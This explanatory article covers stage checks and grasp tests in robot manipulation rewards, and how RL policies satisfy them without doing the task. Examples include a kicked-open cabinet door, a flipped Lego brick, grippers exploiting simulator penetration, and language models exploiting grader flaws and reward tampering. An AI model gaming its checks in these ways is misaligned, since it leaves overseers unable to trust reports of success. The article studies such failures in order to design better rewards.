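# Simulator-state stage checks and learned stage classifiers in robot manipulation rewards

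## Stages, indicators and what a robot can observe

Robot manipulation is the handling of objects, such as picking up a part, opening a door or plugging in a cable. Robots now learn many manipulation skills through reinforcement learning, in which a robot, or a simulated copy of one, tries a task many times while a program computes a score, called the reward, at every time step. The policy is the rule that turns sensor readings into the next movement. Training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward over one attempt, called an episode, though most algorithms count later rewards slightly less than earlier ones. Only the reward defines the task, so if the reward is wrong, training will still increase it.

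In one manipulation task, an arm with a two-finger gripper has to pick up a cube from a table and hold it still at a marked point in the air. *DrS* (Mu, Liu and Su, 2024) uses this task with a large set of objects instead of the cube. The task counts as complete when the object is within 2.5 centimetres of the point and both the arm and the object have nearly stopped moving. The obvious reward is 1 when that condition holds and 0 otherwise, which researchers call a sparse reward. It is easy to write down and leaves little doubt about the goal.

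A reward given only for success is also hard to learn from. An untrained policy moves the arm more or less at random, so it almost never closes the gripper on a cube, carries it to a given spot and stops there. *Overcoming Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Demonstrations* (2017) gave this as the reason random trial and error is not a viable way to learn a task like stacking blocks. A policy with some prior skill can have the same problem. In *World-Gymnast* (2026), a pretrained policy often moved the arm in the right direction in simulation but seldom finished the task, so nearly every attempt scored 0. Training relied on comparing better attempts with worse ones, which was impossible when the scores were all the same, so the researchers switched to adding up partial rewards along the way.

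### Stages and the semi-sparse reward

To give partial credit, a reward needs defined stages, which are steps the robot must complete on the way to success. In the cube task, the gripper has to hold the cube, the cube has to reach the marked point, and everything has to come to rest. A stage indicator is a yes-or-no test of whether the current state has reached a given stage. In *DrS*, the grasp test checks whether both fingers touch the object with non-zero force, and the other tests compare a distance and some speeds with fixed thresholds. The designer chooses how to divide a task into stages. *STARE-VLA* (2025), for example, divides pick-and-place into reaching, grasping, transporting and placing.

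Once the stages are numbered, the simplest reward gives a state at stage *k* a reward of *k*. Mu and colleagues call this the semi-sparse reward. Suppose an episode lasts ten time steps. At stage 0 the gripper does not yet hold the cube, at stage 1 it does, at stage 2 the cube is at the point, and at stage 3 everything is still. Three made-up attempts would score as follows.

| Attempt | Steps spent at stages 0, 1, 2, 3 | Total, sparse reward | Total, semi-sparse reward |
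|---|---|---|---|
| Grasps, carries, stops at the point | 4, 3, 2, 1 | 1 | 0 + 3 + 4 + 3 = 10 |
| Grasps, then drops the cube | 7, 3, 0, 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Never touches the cube | 10, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |

The sparse reward is the same whether the robot drops the cube or just waves its arm in the air. The semi-sparse reward distinguishes the two cases, and training can use the difference, but the reward is constant within a stage. A gripper one centimetre from the cube earns 0, as does one thirty centimetres away. When Mu and colleagues trained policies on the semi-sparse reward alone, they got limited success within their training budget, which they attributed to the difficulty of exploring with so few signals.

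Designers often fill the gaps between stages with finer reward terms written by hand. The reward in *Collaborative Loco-Manipulation for Pick-and-Place Tasks with Dynamic Reward Curriculum* (2025) combines the robot's current stage number with terms for the gripper's angle and the object's height and distance from the goal. Such terms take work to design; the developers of ManiSkill, a collection of simulated manipulation tasks, told Mu and colleagues that they had spent over a month on the reward for opening a cabinet door.

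### What the simulator stores and what the robot measures

All of these tests depend on facts about the cube, which a simulator already has. Its physics engine must store the pose (position and orientation) of every object, the angle of every hinge and the force at every contact to compute the next time step. A stage indicator can read these values directly.

A real arm has encoders that measure its joint angles, usually one or more cameras, and sometimes touch sensors in the fingers. None of these directly measures the pose of the cube. For the "all is still" check, the encoders can show whether the arm is still, but the robot needs another source for the cube's speed. It also can't directly read the angle of a cabinet door, because it has no encoder in the hinge. Information that the simulator holds exactly and a real robot cannot read directly is called privileged state.

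Despite that gap, many teams write rewards from privileged state and then put the resulting policies on real robots. They can do this because a finished policy does not need its reward. Training uses the reward to update the policy, but after training the robot only has to turn sensor readings into movements. Mu and colleagues make this point about their stage indicators. The policy itself must still work without privileged state.

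The common solution is teacher-student distillation. *Manipulation with two-stage training*, a worked example in the documentation of the Genesis World simulator, uses it to train an arm to position its gripper over a box. The two "stages" are phases of training, not stages of the task. In the first, reinforcement learning trains a teacher policy whose input is 14 numbers from the simulator: the offset from gripper to box, the gripper's orientation, and the box's position and orientation. The reward is also computed from exact poses, and rises towards 1 as reference points on the gripper line up with reference points on the box. In the second stage, a student network learns to copy the teacher's movements without using the reward. Its input is a pair of small camera images and the gripper's pose, which the arm can work out from its own joints.

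The same approach works for much harder tasks. In *Sim-to-Real Reinforcement Learning for Vision-Based Dexterous Manipulation on Humanoids*, Lin, Sachdev and colleagues (2025) taught a two-handed robot to pass an object from one hand to the other. They split the handover into four steps: one hand touches the object, the object rises to a place near the other hand, the other hand touches it, and the object reaches its goal. The rewards for these steps use the distances from fingertips to marked contact points and from the object to its target, which are known exactly in simulation. The deployed policy uses camera images and the robot's joint readings.

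A teacher may act on information that the images do not contain, in which case a student that sees only images cannot copy it faithfully. In *One Phase Is Enough*, Marangola, Bronars and colleagues (2026) measured the resulting loss on a task of pushing a T-shaped block into place. Their distilled student succeeded in 93.6% of simulated episodes but only 30.0% of 30 trials on a real arm. When they instead trained the camera policy from the start by reinforcement learning in the simulator, without a teacher, it succeeded 99.3% of the time in simulation and 76.7% on the arm. This is strong evidence against distillation but not against privileged rewards, because the simulator still supplied the reward for the better policy, and the critic, a second network that helped with training, still read privileged state.

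### When learning happens on the robot itself

Training on a real robot requires a score for every attempt, but the robot has no privileged state from which to compute one. The reward therefore can't depend on such state, even if it is needed only in training. Distillation doesn't help, because the teacher would have no exact state to learn from either.

Mu and colleagues (2024) thought this case infrequent, since real-world training is expensive and can be unsafe. That is still fair for humanoids with many-fingered hands, but it was already going out of date for single arms and pairs of arms. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) presented HIL-SERL, a system that learned to seat memory cards, clip cables and assemble furniture entirely on real arms. Most tasks took between one and two and a half hours of training,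 with a person stepping in to correct the robot, and the final policies succeeded in every evaluation trial. A good reason to accept the trouble of real-world training is that it avoids matching a simulator to real contact physics, which Lin and colleagues describe as difficult or even impossible.

HIL-SERL takes its reward from a success classifier, a model trained to detect from camera images whether the task is done. To collect training data, an operator steers the robot by hand for about five minutes, recording roughly 200 examples of success and 1,000 of anything else. The classifier is generally right on more than 95% of held-out examples. Such classifiers are still common. *PAKT* (2026), for example, trains one per task and gives a reward of 1 whenever the classifier's output exceeds 0.85.

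A team could instead estimate the missing state from the robot's own sensors and write the reward as if the estimate were exact. Gao, Anilkumar and colleagues did this in *Reinforcement Learning from Real-Robot Interaction without High-Quality State Estimates* (2026), where a small humanoid learned to dribble a ball into a goal. The ball kept leaving the camera's view, so they switched off the progress reward whenever the ball was not freshly tracked. The scoring bonus depended on the ball's estimated position, which could be wrong, and they judged real goals separately when they reported results.

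### Two jobs for a learned model

HIL-SERL's classifier detects only whether the whole task has succeeded. In a task with stages, a learned model could replace hand-written code in two different ways, and papers that describe a "learned stage reward" may mean either.

One use of a learned model is to score progress within a stage. While the arm is still reaching for the cube, the model can give a higher score to a gripper about to close on it than to one drifting to the side. *DrS* trains a stage discriminator for each stage to score how likely a state is to lead to the next stage. These scores vary within a stage, where the semi-sparse reward is constant. The stage number still comes from simulator data, including contact forces, so a team that wants to train this way on a real robot has to determine the stage by other means.

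The other job is to decide which stage the robot is in. A stage estimator is a trained model that does this from observations such as video, and it replaces the stage indicator. *SARM2* (2026) contains one. Some systems do both jobs. According to *Reasoning on Call* (2026), VICtoR identifies the stage and then evaluates progress within it, while SARM predicts stage and progress together and uses the result to select and reweight human demonstrations. Stage estimators are also needed for demonstrations recorded on a real robot, because these come without simulator state.

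Misidentifying the stage can distort the reward more than misjudging progress within it. *DrS* caps the score within a stage so that it can never lift a state above the next stage. A bad discriminator can therefore mislead the arm only about how to get through its current stage. But a stage estimator that mistakes "reaching" for "grasped" adds a whole unit of reward at every time step while the mistake lasts.

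### False positives and exploitation

That mistake is a false positive, meaning a state or execution that an indicator or classifier accepts although the robot has not achieved the stage or the task. Suppose a camera-based grasp check wrongly passes when the open gripper hovers right in front of the cube and hides the gap. A policy that holds the gripper there from the second time step to the tenth collects 9 points in the episode above. Actually completing the task earns 10, but early in training the policy rarely does so, and 9 is higher than the scores of 0 and 3 it is compared with. If the faulty check were the one for "cube at the point", triggering it for the same nine steps would earn 18, more than completing the task. Exploitation is a policy's learned use of such false positives to collect reward without doing what the designer intended.

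A check's error rate on a typical set of images is therefore a poor guide to how much harm the check will do. The cleanest experiments on this come from language-model training, where programs and other models grade written answers. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies and found that whether the policy can learn to trigger an error matters more than how frequent the error is. Scattered errors partly cancel out. In one study, researchers flipped the reward on 40% of the questions, and the model still reached 72.02% on a mathematics test, against 75.85% with clean rewards. In another, the grader always accepted answers containing the word "python", and accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. In the same experiments, the model did not exploit an error that occurred only half the time.

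The rarity of a false positive gives limited protection, because training makes any rewarded behavior more frequent. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) describes a simulated arm that can tamper with its own reward in a small region of space. Random movements are very unlikely to trigger the tampering, but once an episode happened to place the arm's target inside the region, a standard learning algorithm consistently found it. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) shows that training can reinforce a false positive that scores no higher than real success, as long as it outscores the other attempts it competes with, most of which are plain failures.

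A learned model's accuracy is measured on examples collected before policy training, but training then takes the policy into out-of-distribution states, unlike those the model learned from, where its output is unreliable. The scene can also change. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found in *EvoHIL* that a fixed success classifier agreed poorly with human judgements after the lighting changed. In that system, a false positive ends the episode early and enters the training data as a success, which distorts later estimates of which actions are worth taking. HIL-SERL collects extra examples of whatever fools the classifier, which works for errors that someone has noticed.

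Exact simulator state removes measurement error, but a stage indicator computed from it can still give false positives. For example, a grasp check based on contact forces can pass when two fingers are pressing on a cube but cannot lift it.

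## Stage checks read from simulator state in ManiSkill, robosuite and Meta-World

ManiSkill, robosuite and Meta-World are collections of simulated tasks that supply many of the stage indicators in this field. ManiSkill runs on the SAPIEN physics simulator, and the other two run on the MuJoCo physics engine. Researchers still train on these tasks. For example, *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models* (2026) used Meta-World 2.0.0 and ManiSkill 3.0.0. The checks are short, often a single comparison between a number and a threshold, and two checks with the same name can accept quite different states.

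### The ManiSkill checks

Mu and colleagues trained policies on three ManiSkill tasks: carrying an object to a point in mid-air, turning on a faucet, and opening a cabinet door with an arm on a mobile base. Their stage indicators are listed below, with the privileged simulator quantity each one uses and what a real robot would need instead.

| Check | Passes when | Privileged quantity | What a real robot would need |
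|---|---|---|---|
| Object or door handle grasped | Both fingers touch it with non-zero impulse | Contact impulse on each finger | Touch sensors in both fingers |
| Object placed | It is within 2.5 cm of the goal | Object position | Camera tracking, or the gripper's position if the grip is firm |
| Arm and object stationary | All joints are under 0.2 rad/s and the object is under 3 cm/s | Object speed | Joint encoders for the arm, tracking for the object |
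| Faucet handle moving | It turns faster than 0.01 rad/s | Speed of the faucet's joint | Very fine tracking of the handle |
| Faucet turned on | The handle is past 90% of its joint limit | Joint angle and limit | An angle estimate, and knowledge of where the handle stops |
| Door open | The hinge is past 90% of its joint limit | Hinge angle and limit | An angle estimate, and knowledge of where the door stops |
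| Door stationary | It is under 0.1 m/s and 1 rad/s | Door speed | Tracking of the door |

Mu and colleagues added only the "grasped" and "handle moving" checks. The other thresholds come from ManiSkill's own success conditions, which test only whether an attempt ended in the right state.

The faucet threshold of 0.01 radians per second is so low that almost any nudge passes, whichever part of the robot causes it. At that speed, a quarter turn would take more than two and a half minutes. The check also switches off when the handle stops, so a robot that turns the faucet halfway and pauses to adjust its grip goes back to stage 0.

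The "stationary" check reads speeds at a single instant. A cube drifting at just under 3 centimetres per second takes more than a second and a half to cross the 5-centimetre-wide region around the goal. If the arm's joints are also slow enough, the cube passes both "placed" and "stationary" the whole way across without stopping. This is harmless for most purposes, but it doesn't quite meet the task description's requirement to "hold still".

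### How ManiSkill decides that a gripper holds something

The grasp check is harder to get right because a simulator has no single number that shows whether an object is held, so the programmer has to infer a grasp from contacts. According to ManiSkill's *Advanced Features* documentation page, the function `is_grasping` computes the forces between the robot and a chosen object, and for a two-finger gripper it tests whether both fingers are in contact with that object.

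The forces come from the physics engine. SAPIEN's *Contact* describes the contact record, which lists the impulse at each contact point. An impulse is a force multiplied by the time it acts. ManiSkill runs 100 physics steps per second by default, so a steady force of one newton produces an impulse of 0.01 newton-seconds per step. The policy acts 20 times per second, so each action spans five physics steps.

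The DrS version also limits the contact angle, using a default value that Mu and colleagues kept. ManiSkill 3 adds a minimum force. In its code for the Panda, a common research arm, each finger must register at least 0.5 newtons by default, and the force must point within 85 degrees of that finger's opening direction. Other robots may use different values, because in the programming reference, ManiSkill's *mani_skill.agents*, `is_grasping` is an abstract method that each robot's code must implement.

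The angle test rejects contact on the back of a finger. An object between the two fingers pushes each of them outward, in the direction that would open the gripper, while an object touching the back of a finger pushes it the other way. The test rejects almost no contact between two flat finger pads. Friction can tilt the contact force away from the opening direction, but tilting it by more than 85 degrees would take a friction coefficient above 11, and rubber on dry concrete has a coefficient of about 1. The force minimum screens out the lightest grazes, but neither check tests whether the grip could carry the object.

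Two fingers that each press with force *F* can hold up a weight of at most 2*μF*, where *μ* is the friction coefficient. With ManiSkill's default material friction of 0.3 and the grasp check's 0.5-newton minimum, the limit is 0.3 newtons, the weight of about 30 grams. In an example from the documentation of Franka Robotics, which makes the Panda, the gripper picks up a 50-gram stone, which weighs about 0.49 newtons. At ManiSkill's default friction, a gripper pressing with the minimum force would pass the grasp check but let the stone slip. The Franka example uses a force of 5 newtons, which would hold about six times the stone's weight if each finger pressed that hard.

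On a real Franka arm, the gripper's grasp command takes the object's expected width and a tolerance, in this case 3 centimetres plus or minus 5 millimetres. It then tests whether the fingers stopped within that range. The test needs no contact data, but someone has to know the object's width beforehand, and any other object of about the same width would also pass.

A false positive matters more when a lot of reward depends on the check. A cube-picking reward in *ManiSkill3* (2024) gives up to 1 for bringing the gripper's centre close to the cube, 1 for holding the gripper level, and up to 2 for closing the fingers to the cube's width once the centre is near enough. Passing the grasp check adds 1 immediately and up to 3 more as the arm's joints approach a set posture. Hitting the table subtracts 2. With the gripper level, a policy can get at most 4 before the check passes and up to 8 afterwards.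 A gripper that merely touches the cube gets the immediate 1 but probably not much of the other 3, because it loses contact as soon as the arm moves away.

Some newer checks also test where the robot holds the object. *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense* (2026) has tasks such as picking up a hot pan, where only a grip on the handle is acceptable. Its simulator already stores many possible grasps for each object, and the researchers labelled these as good or bad for the task. Once the robot has touched and lifted the object, the check finds the five stored grasps nearest to the point midway between the fingertips. The attempt succeeds if at least three of them are labelled good. The distance doesn't include the gripper's orientation, so a grasp from an odd angle can pass. The check also needs the pan's exact pose to locate the stored grasps, so it reads more privileged state than a contact test.

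### robosuite and Meta-World

robosuite's standard grasp check is looser than ManiSkill's. It returns true when at least one part of the left finger pad and one part of the right finger pad are in contact with the object. There is no minimum force and no angle. A real robot would need a touch sensor on each pad, though a simple on-off sensor would be enough.

robosuite also pays less for a grasp. In its cube-lifting task, the shaped reward gives up to 1 for reaching the cube and a flat 0.25 while the grasp check passes. Lifting the cube more than 4 centimetres above the table replaces both with 2.25. In the pick-and-place task, where the robot sorts objects into bins, reaching pays at most 0.1, a grasp raises the reward to 0.35, lifting can bring it to 0.5, and hovering over the right bin to 0.7. The lifting part is available only while the grasp check passes, so the check works there as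 a gate as well as a bonus.

A contact test can also miss a real grasp. *HACMan++* (2024) used a very similar check in MuJoCo, requiring contact on the inner side of both fingertips. When the gripper held an object by a corner, the engine sometimes reported contact on only one side, even though the arm could lift the object. A reward with this check would withhold the bonus despite the successful grasp. *HACMan++* therefore also counts an object as grasped if it is above the table by at least twice its largest dimension.

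For an object 5 centimetres long, that means 10 centimetres, so the check doesn't detect a corner grip until the object is well off the table. An object resting on top of another could also pass the height test with no gripper near it. In HACMan++, the check determines which movements the robot may choose next, so if it misses a grasp, the robot can't choose the movements meant for carrying the object.

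Meta-World's pick-and-place task puts height at the centre of its grasp test. The version 2 reward adds its grasp bonus when three things are true:

- the point between the fingertips is within 2 centimetres of the object;
- the gripper is not completely closed;
- the object is more than 1 centimetre above its starting height.

This test doesn't use contact data. A real robot could measure the gripper opening with its encoders, but to check the other two conditions it would have to track the object's position with a camera to within about a centimetre. The bonus is 1 plus up to 5 more, increasing as the object nears its goal, and the reward jumps to 10 when the object is within 5 centimetres of the goal.

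| Task | What the grasp test reads | Bonus when it passes | Two fingers touching a cube they cannot lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| ManiSkill 3, cube picking | Force and angle on each finger | 1, plus up to 3 for posture | Passes if each finger presses hard enough |
| robosuite, cube lifting | Contact on each finger pad | 0.25 | Passes |
| Meta-World, pick-and-place | Distance, gripper opening, object height | 1, plus up to 5 for nearing the goal | Fails, as the cube has not risen |

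The bonuses are on different scales, so they are best compared within a task. Meta-World's test is the most reliable of the three at handling a weak touch because it checks for the result of a grasp. It therefore gives no bonus when the fingers close, which is when a bonus could most help a policy early in training. Meta-World covers that period with a separate, continuous term for how well the fingers surround the object.

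### A cabinet door in three attempts

The door task combines several of these checks. Mu and colleagues divide it into approaching the handle, then grasping it and pulling the door, and finally releasing the handle and keeping the door steady. Their code has two indicators, "handle grasped" and "door open", and takes the third from the task's success signal, which requires the door to be both open and stationary. A speed test alone would pass at the start, when the door is shut and nothing has moved.

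A door that can swing through 90 degrees counts as "open" once it passes 81 degrees. Suppose the robot makes three attempts. In the first, it grips the handle, pulls the door open and lets go. In the second, it touches the handle with both fingers but too lightly to pull. In the third, it never goes near the handle, but drives its base forward, catches the side of the door and knocks it open.

Between the two indicators and the reward there is one more operation, a loop around this line:

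`stage_indicators[i-1] |= stage_indicators[i]`

The `|=` operator sets the left-hand value to true if either value is true. With two indicators, the loop runs once and sets "handle grasped" to true whenever "door open" is true. If the stage number is the count of passed checks, with task success as the last check, the attempts get the following stage numbers.

| Moment | Fingers on handle | Door open | "Grasped" after the extra line | Stage |
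|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm grip, door shut | Yes | No | Yes | 1 |
| Weak touch, door shut | Yes | No | Yes | 1 |
| Door pulled open, still held and moving | Yes | Yes | Yes | 2 |
| Handle released, door open and still | No | Yes | Yes | 3 |
| Door kicked open, still swinging | No | Yes | Yes | 2 |
| Kicked door, now still | No | Yes | Yes | 3 |

A weak touch on the handle earns the same reward as a firm grip. Because the door stays shut, a policy that only touches the handle earns less than one that learns to pull. Kicking the door open earns the full reward, because the checks at the end of the episode give the same results as when the robot opens the door by the handle.

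The extra line handles the case where the door is open and the robot has let go of the handle. The raw grasp check then fails because no finger is on the handle. Without the line, the count would be 2 instead of 3, and a robot that held on to the handle would score higher than one that released it as the task intends. The line removes that penalty by treating an open door as proof of an earlier grasp. This inference is valid only if the door cannot be opened without grasping the handle.

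(The loop runs from the first indicator to the last, which is fine for two. With three, a true value at the end would travel back only one place. Anyone copying the code for a longer task should run the loop in the opposite direction.)

The reward could instead record whether the grasp check had passed earlier in the episode. A door kicked open would then fail the "grasped" check, at least if the robot had not brushed the handle first. But the reward would depend on past states as well as the present one. The same open door would sometimes give a reward of 3 and sometimes 2, and a policy whose input is only the present state could not distinguish the two cases.

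Mu and colleagues removed all single-door cabinets from the task, explaining that a robot can solve these by kicking the side of the door and that a sparse reward is enough to learn the kick. That left four doors for learning the reward and six for testing it. They don't say why the kick works on single doors in particular, but presumably a neighbouring door or panel blocks it on other cabinets.

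Removing these cabinets was reasonable because they wanted to compare rewards on tasks where a sparse reward falls short, and a cabinet that a robot can kick open doesn't provide such a task. Deleting the extra line wouldn't have helped, because the kick satisfies ManiSkill's own success condition, which checks the door's angle and speed but not the handle. The removal left the checks unchanged, so a robot that knocks open one of the remaining doors still gets the full reward.

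Whether that counts as a false positive depends on the stage. The door is open, which might satisfy someone who only wanted it open, but "handle grasped" is wrong. If somebody used these indicators to label training data for a stage estimator, the labels would include grasps that never happened.

ManiSkill's hand-written reward for the same task credits opening only while the gripper is at the handle. Mu and colleagues reprint this reward, which takes far more code than their indicators. It adds 0.5 when sample points on both fingers are within 1 centimetre of the handle and the point between the fingertips is inside the handle's shape. Opening the door far enough adds another 3.5 but ends a separate bonus of up to 1.5 for moving the door, and a still door adds 1 more. *Abstract-to-Executable Trajectory Translation for One-Shot Task Generalization* (2022) describes a similar gate in the original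 ManiSkill drawer reward, where the opening reward starts once the gripper is within a set distance of the drawer. A kick with the base gets none of these opening rewards if the gripper is elsewhere. However, the checks don't require a grasp, so a robot could also get the rewards by hooking a finger behind the handle.

*From Instruction to Event* (2026) counts success only if the robot stays connected to the handle while it drives the door to a target angle, so kicking the door open fails no matter how far it swings. For a washing machine, the target is 0.507 radians (about 29 degrees), with a tolerance of 0.05.

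robosuite's door task has no grasp check. Success means only that the hinge has turned more than 0.3 radians, about 17 degrees. But the door has a latch by default, and it won't open until something turns the handle, so the simulated mechanism itself blocks a plain kick.

Meta-World's door task has no latch and no contact test. It reports a value called `grasp_success`, which is true whenever the policy's gripper command is at or above the midpoint of its range, where higher values mean closing, so a gripper closing on empty air passes. Unlike the other checks here, a real robot could reproduce this one exactly because it always has its own commands, but the check measures what the policy tried to do rather than what happened. The reward for opening the door doesn't depend on `grasp_success`, and it is 10 once the handle is within 8 centimetres of its target, regardless of what moved the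 door.

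## How policies satisfy simulator checks without doing the task

The robot that kicked open a cabinet door passed checks that read the hinge angle and the door's speed exactly. Even with exact readings, the designer may have chosen to measure a quantity that the robot can change without achieving the stage. If the quantity is a sensible choice, the simulated physics may still let the robot reach the required value with a movement that would fail in the real world.

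*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 accounts of unexpected behavior in AI systems, also separates flawed rewards from flawed environments. Researchers usually repair a flawed reward by rewriting it, and a flawed environment by fixing the bug or adding the missing constraint. Dharna, Lu and colleagues call the boundary fuzzy, and researchers working on robot grasping have changed the reward to work around faults in the simulated physics.

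### The flipped brick

In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated arm to pick up one Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another. The policy received the exact position and orientation of both bricks, and each episode lasted 150 steps, or 7.5 seconds. The policy learned nothing when rewarded only for the finished stack, so they added rewards for earlier stages. In the published version, the policy earned 0.125 per step while the fingers were around the first brick, 0.25 while the brick counted as grasped, and 1 once it was stacked.

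The grasp test uses the brick's height rather than contact data. It passes when the brick is at least 3 centimetres above the table, which the paper describes as "only possible if the arm is holding the brick". But during design, Popov and colleagues had computed the reward from what they call the wrong reference point on the brick, and the policy flipped the brick over instead of lifting it.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet* (Irpan, 2018) identified the point whose height determined the reward as the brick's bottom face. So did *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), a post from DeepMind, where Popov and colleagues had done the work. When a brick lies upside down, its bottom face is on top. The post made it sound as if the reward grew with height, and a reader asked why the policy hadn't put the brick upside down on the other one, which would have raised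 the bottom face further. Krakovna replied under the post that the reward was a fixed amount once the face was more than 3 centimetres up, so flipping the brick was enough to get it.

With the published reward weights, a policy that flips the brick in the first second and then does nothing would collect 0.25 on each of the remaining 130 steps, or 32.5 in total. Keeping the fingers around the brick for the whole episode earns 18.75. Policies that reliably stack average more than 100, but a policy early in training almost never stacks anything, so flipping is the best behavior it is likely to find.

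The final condition in the paper's main text requires the brick to be 3 centimetres above the table but does not specify which point replaced the bottom face. The brick's centre would be a better choice than the bottom face because turning the brick upside down hardly moves it, though standing a long brick on its end would raise it. The brick's current lowest point would be safer still, because it reaches 3 centimetres only when the whole brick is at least that high. A brick tossed in the air would still pass this check briefly.

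For the finished stack, Krakovna and colleagues suggest requiring that the brick's top face is above its bottom face and that its bottom face lines up with the top of the other brick. The first condition alone would reject a flipped brick. They also note that intermediate rewards can change which policy is best unless they are potential-based, meaning that each reward is the change in a score from one step to the next. Flipping the brick would then earn 0.25 once instead of at every step, which limits the damage from a bad test even if nobody has noticed the error.

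Popov and colleagues report two other failures that better height measurement would not have fixed. Some policies gripped the brick in a way that made stacking impossible. Others held the brick and never stacked it, because they would have lost the grasp reward before gaining the stacking reward. The arm had grasped the brick in both cases, so neither is a false positive.

Irpan gives two standard remedies, dropping the intermediate rewards or adjusting them until the policy behaves as intended. Adjusting them can replace one exploit with another. In a story he heard second-hand, a researcher rewarded a simulated hand for how far it drove a nail in, and the hand punched the nail. The researcher added a reward for picking up the hammer, and the hand then picked it up and threw it at the nail.

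Popov and colleagues dropped the intermediate rewards by starting episodes at random points along a trained controller's successful attempts, so that some began with the brick almost in place. A reward for the finished stack was then enough, and every training run produced a robust policy within a million steps, which took less than an hour on 16 simulated robots. This method requires a working controller or a human demonstrator before training starts.

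### Contact that works only in simulation

*Toward Sim-to-Real Directional Semantic Grasping* (Iqbal, Tremblay and colleagues, 2019) uses a grasp test that is hard to fault. A simulated Baxter robot learns to pick up a particular object from a particular side, using a small image from its wrist camera. The robot makes five moves, closes its gripper and lifts. It gets the reward only if the gripper still holds the object after the lift, which requires enough force between the fingertips to keep the object in place.

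The policy learned to press the gripper down onto the object until the gripper snapped into place around it. A real gripper can't do this because real cans and boxes are too rigid to let the fingers through. In the simulator, the gripper did hold and lift the object, so the test correctly reported a grasp.

Iqbal and colleagues blame a deficiency in the physics engine but do not describe it further. The likely cause is collision handling. Physics engines commonly let two bodies overlap slightly and then push them apart over the next few steps, so a finger forced deep enough into an object may come out on the wrong side.

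They penalized contact forces at the fingertips before the grasp attempt. A normal grasp puts little force on the fingertips on the way down, so it loses almost no reward, while pressing on the object loses much more. The flaw in the engine remains, so a policy could still exploit it without loading the fingertips early. The penalty may also discourage harmless light contact.

On a real Baxter, the resulting policies grasped a mustard bottle from above in every trial and a meat can in 83.3% of trials, but a soup can in only 33.3%. Iqbal and colleagues don't compare training with and without the penalty, so we can't tell from these figures how much it helped. The policies did even worse on the soup can in simulation, where friction was lower than in reality and the gripper kept slipping off the can's curved surface.

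Too much simulated friction is more dangerous than too little, because a policy can pass the lift check with a grip too weak to hold the real object. Two fingers can hold a weight of at most 2*μF*, where *μ* is the friction coefficient and *F* is the force each finger applies. A 200-gram object weighs about 2 newtons, so each finger must press with about 1 newton if the simulated coefficient is 1, but with about 2 newtons if the real coefficient is 0.5. A policy that presses with 1.2 newtons per finger will pass every lift check in the simulator but drop the real object.

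*Closing the Reality Gap* (2025), from ByteDance's Seed research group, reports this problem in five-fingered hands. In the usual training setup, the object lies on a table and the hand has to approach it, turn, and close its fingers. Policies trained this way often exploit the simulator's unrealistic friction, for example by using precarious two-finger pinches that fail on a real hand.

The ByteDance group therefore fixed the hand palm up and dropped objects into it. The policy had to catch each object and hold it steady. This setup has no approach phase in which the policy could exploit the physics, and it favors closing several fingers around the object, a grip that depends less on friction. The group also varied the objects' mass, size, shape and friction, so a pinch that needs high friction should fail in some episodes.

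This argument is plausible, but catching probably isn't the whole explanation. Another term in the reward penalises the four fingers opposite the thumb for bending by different amounts, which already discourages a pinch between the thumb and one finger. Catching also leaves out approaching the object, which a robot must still do to pick things up from a table.

Widely used physics engines have similar gaps. Dharna and colleagues recount a hide-and-seek experiment in which simulated players forced ramps through the arena walls by pushing them into a corner at just the right angle. The experiment ran in MuJoCo, the engine that robosuite and Meta-World use.

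A success rate doesn't show whether a policy relied on such physics. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey, notes that Omnigrasp reports 94.6% grasp success on a set of human grasps but doesn't report penetration, the depth to which hand and object overlap. Another method calculates penetration only for the reference motions that the policy imitates, not for the policy's own movements. The survey recommends, as a starting point, reporting the maximum penetration and the share of frames in which it exceeds 2 millimetres. These measurements would probably have exposed the snapping gripper, but they wouldn't expose a weak pinch, because excess friction produces no overlap.

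### Disturbing the object after the grasp

To reject grips that touch an object but could not carry it, some researchers disturb the object before they pay for the grasp.

*Leveraging Contact Forces for Learning to Grasp* (Merzić, Bogdanovic and colleagues, 2018) used a drop test with a simulated three-fingered hand. The policy had ten seconds to close the fingers around an object. The simulator then pushed the object upwards with 12 newtons for half a second and downwards for another half-second. The grasp passed if the object stayed within a region 5 centimetres across, centred on its position before the test.

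Twelve newtons is the weight of about 1.2 kilograms. Gravity was switched off throughout, so a loose 1-kilogram object would move 1.5 metres during the first push alone. A two-finger gripper with ManiSkill's default friction would have to press with 20 newtons per finger to resist the push by friction, which is 40 times the minimum force in ManiSkill's grasp check.

A poor grip can still pass the test in several ways. Both pushes are vertical, so the test doesn't detect a grip that is weak sideways. A grip also passes if the object shifts by up to 2.5 centimetres or rotates in the hand. The base of the hand stays fixed, so the test doesn't cover the forces from an arm carrying the object. Without gravity, the object can't fall while the fingers close, as a real one could.

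Zhang, Andrussow and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Tactile Sensing for Learning Reach and Grasp*, included the lift. After the policy has grasped an object on a table, their stability check raises the arm, holds it there, applies random forces to the object and waits. Throughout, the simulator monitors whether both fingers are in contact with the object and adds up the time it stays in the grasp. The reward is

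1000 × (time in hand) / (duration of the check).

The gripper had two rounded fingertips. In the check, only about 15% of grasps computed in advance by a standard method succeeded, compared with about 60% for the trained policies. Part of the difficulty came from the fingertips, which touch an object at little more than a point. With flat fingers and the same training, the success rate rose to 93%.

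The table compares a simple two-finger contact test with the two stricter tests in five situations, assuming that each test suits the robot.

| Situation | Both fingers in contact | Drop test | Stability check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fingers touch the object too lightly to lift it | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| Brick flipped over and left on the table | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Object loose inside closed fingers | Passes when both touch it | Passes if it moves little enough | Paid while both fingers touch it |
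| Firm grip that relies on excess friction | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Firm grip that makes the next stage impossible | Passes | Passes | Passes |

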